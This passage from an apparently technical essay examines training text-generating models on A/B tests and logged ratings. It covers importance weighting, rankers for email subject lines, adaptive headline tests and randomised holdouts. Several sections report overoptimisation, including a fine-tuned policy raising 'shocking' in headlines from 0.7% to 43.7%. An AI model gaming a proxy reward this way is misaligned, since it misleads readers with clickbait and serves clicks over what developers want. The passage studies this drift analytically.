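One possible reason is that the ratings are all positive. The ordinary outcome model gives every text a positive score, and these texts came from Llama 2 before any fine-tuning, so training pushes the policy towards generic text. The negated model pushes it away from generic text and towards the speeches in the experiment. These effects cancel out in a large enough sample but may not in a small one. CPO similarly raises the probability of every text with a positive rating, including unconvincing ones. Some of its advantage over imitation training could therefore come from imitating the texts more. Repeating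 the training with shuffled ratings would measure how much of the advantage this explains.

The test is weaker evidence for combining data than it looks. Negating every rating is a harsh test, but the error in a real log is usually partial and harder to notice. The "log" also used the same texts and readers as the experiment, so the results don't show that a large log improves on a small experiment. Finally, Lin and colleagues estimated $p(t)$ with a language model, which they found worked better in practice, so the probabilities were only approximately correct.

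GPT-4's verdicts are noisy too. On the Hong Kong texts, its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each text in a pair was equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other even less (0.17), so GPT-4 was no worse a judge than another person. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, so the true differences may be larger than the tables show. But a bias peculiar to GPT-4 could shift win rates in either direction.

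Long texts cause a further problem because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the policy is 5% more likely than the experiment to produce each token, the weight is about 130 after 100 tokens and 17,000 after 200. If instead the log of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 reactions to 100-token texts carry about as much information as 370 unweighted ones. For 400-token texts, the equivalent is about 18. Lin and colleagues had to stabilise their reward estimates to keep the numbers within the range a computer can represent. Importance weighting is therefore much better suited to titles than to a chatbot's long answers.

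### Email subject lines

Developers can avoid these weights by training a ranker on past A/B tests. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra did this in *Causal Alignment* (2024). According to Loghmani, their model's email subject lines got higher click-through rates than lines written by people.

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, explain how the ranker learns. From a test with a worst text $L$, a middling one $M$ and a best one $H$, it learns that changing $M$ into $H$ is better than changing $M$ into $L$:

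$$P(H\succ L\mid M)=\sigma\big(s(H;M)-s(L;M)\big)$$

All comparisons come from within one test, so differences between tests cancel.

Lee and colleagues used such a ranker at Meta to guide a language model. The model writes five versions of a text, the ranker orders them, and the model uses the ranking to write five more. People review the best candidates, which then go into a new experiment. In the main test, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 promotional emails, 10 written by people and 40 by the model. The model's best email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the model wrote all of the top six. Two smaller campaigns had gains of 46.7% and 36.2%.

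The ranker was poor at picking the best email. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, below the average human email. Its top 10 included none of the six emails that beat the best human one, and its top 30 included five. Lee and colleagues take this as useful recall, but a random 30 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The ranker had already helped to choose the candidates, though, so it may be better at rejecting bad texts than at ordering good ones.

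The gains come from the whole procedure, and it is unclear how much the ranker added, because none of the emails came from the same language model without the ranker. The model also had 40 attempts while the human writers had 10, which by itself favours the model when only the best of each group counts.

Training on randomised comparisons also didn't prevent overoptimisation. Lee and colleagues scored revised texts with a second ranker, trained on different experiments. The average total gain in score was 0.36 after one round of revision, 0.22 after two and 0.16 after three, so they stopped after one round.

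### Headline tests that adapt as they run

An ordinary A/B test sends as many readers to bad headlines as to good ones. This is a problem for news, which may be stale before the test ends. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) starts from a language model's predictions and corrects them using readers' responses. The study used 17,681 of Upworthy's headline tests, with 277 million impressions in total.

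Ye and colleagues' best model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, picked the headline with the highest click-through rate in 46.9% of tests, which they describe as only slightly better than guessing. LOLA treats each prediction as if it came from earlier readers. For example, it can count a predicted click-through rate of 1% as 10 clicks from 1,000 impressions. If the true rate is 2%, the combined estimate is about 1.5% after 1,000 real impressions and 1.9% after 9,000. Ye and colleagues tune the number of imaginary impressions on past tests, so an unreliable model has less influence.

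LOLA then shows the headline with the highest plausible click rate, which is the current estimate plus a margin that shrinks as data comes in. In simulations on the Upworthy data, it got 8–9% more clicks than a standard A/B test with little traffic. With more traffic, it got 4–5% more than either the A/B test or the language model alone. It also beat an adaptive test that started without predictions, by 6–7% with little traffic and 2–3% with more.

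Lee and colleagues' email test was adaptive as well. Its first batch split recipients equally among the emails, and later batches gave more recipients to those that were likely to be the best. In a simulation based on the results, with 40 candidates and 100,000 sends, the adaptive design cut the loss from sending weaker emails by about two thirds compared with an equal split. Both designs almost always found an email that beat the best human-written one.

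But an adaptive test can produce a confounded log. A headline that does well in the morning may get most of the evening traffic. If evening readers click more on everything, that headline's overall click rate will be too high relative to the others. Lee and colleagues avoided this in the two smaller campaigns by comparing emails only on the first batch. Developers who want to train on all the batches should compare texts within each batch, or record the assignment probabilities and use them to weight the data.

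### "Shocking" in 44% of headlines

A policy trained on randomised data can still write text its developers don't want. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard fine-tuning on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a talk on this research, Sudhir (2026) put the increase in clickbait phrases at 10 to 25 times.

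The odds of "shocking" rose by a factor of 110, but a small preference could produce this. By the odds formula, if $\beta$ was 0.1, a bonus of 0.47 would be enough, and a headline with that bonus wins only about 62% of comparisons with otherwise equal ones. Readers may click slightly more because of "shocking" itself, or because of something else that tends to appear with it, since random assignment doesn't separate features that occur together. In the first case, the reward model is right about clicks, and the publisher needs to optimise for something other than clicks.

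The proposed remedy has a language model suggest why one headline beat another, for example because it left a question open. The method tests these explanations on the rest of the data and gives the best ones to the policy as guidance during training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. The new method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration. These results are evaluators' judgements, and a live test could give different results.

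### Varying features on purpose

An A/B test compares whichever texts someone happened to write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted interventions, in which developers choose which features to vary, for instance by using pairs of answers that differ only in length. In the earlier table of 1,000 answers, generating all four combinations of length and thoroughness in equal numbers would reduce the correlation between the two from 0.8 to zero.

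The Hong Kong experiment partly worked this way. It assigned themes to texts at random, so a researcher can estimate the effect of mentioning bravery by comparing texts with and without it. This estimate is an average over the other themes in those texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore let the analyst choose the mix of other features to average over. The choice matters whenever a feature's effect depends on the others, as with the word "affordable", which hurts only expensive homes.

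They also suggest asking for feedback where the reward model is least certain, and balancing the varied texts across groups of users. In the listing example, the first queries would add "affordable" to listings for luxury homes and remove it from listings for cheap ones, because the log has the fewest records of these combinations. A few hundred such tests could be more useful than another million rows of ordinary log data. All this requires a language model that can change one feature without changing the others, which the rewriting experiments with GPT-4o showed is hard.

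The most obvious objection to randomised tests is that they need so many views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click-through rate from 3.0% to 3.3%, a test needs about 53,000 views of each text. Detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 0.10% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million. Many companies don't have that many visitors, and those that do lose some sales by showing the weaker text.

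The most informative experiments can be unethical. The abstract of Loghmani's later version lists ethical challenges among the drawbacks of experiments and mentions messages that help patients keep taking their medication. A hospital could fairly randomise between two reminders that its doctors consider equally good, but it shouldn't send patients one that they expect to fail, even if that reminder looks effective in the log and only an experiment could prove otherwise.

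The difficulty of measuring purchases also pushes companies towards quick signals. Purchase data is noisier than engagement data and arrives later. Lee and colleagues reported engagement but not purchases. Kath Pay, an email marketing specialist quoted in EMARKETER's *AI can optimize email campaigns*, says that many email tests stop too early, include too few people or measure only short-term engagement. Even the ten-week test of Facebook ads by Jiang and colleagues was too short to show whether people would tire of the new style after a year. A week-long test of "shocking" might find more clicks but miss the readers who later unsubscribe.

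### Why keep a randomised holdout

Companies that train only on logs can still randomise which text visitors see in a small share of their traffic. Suppose the listing site has a million visits and randomises 1% of them, with "affordable" in half of those titles. With 5,000 visits for each version, the difference in booking rates would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the true difference of −2.5 points would be easy to detect. An estimate from the other 990,000 visits that left out prices would be precise but have the wrong sign.

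The holdout can also guide decisions that would be wrong if based on the log, such as how strongly to regularise a reward model's weights or when to stop training the policy. The holdout has to include texts from the current policy to show when to stop.

Replacing the holdout with a language model's predictions would be cheaper but risky. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that predictions calibrated on human data recovered the treatment effect in Upworthy's tests, but only with certain methods. The conditions for recovering the effect can't be checked for a new kind of text. They also become less plausible the more the new text differs from the texts in past tests, and a policy's outputs keep moving away from those texts during training.

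A holdout becomes less reliable if developers use it too often. If they compare a hundred reward models on the same 10,000 visits, the winner's score will be partly luck, so the final check needs fresh visitors. To detect slow effects, a company can also keep a random group of users on the old policy for several months and compare cancellations or repeat bookings. This delays any improvement for those users, but a big company often needs only 1% of users in the group.
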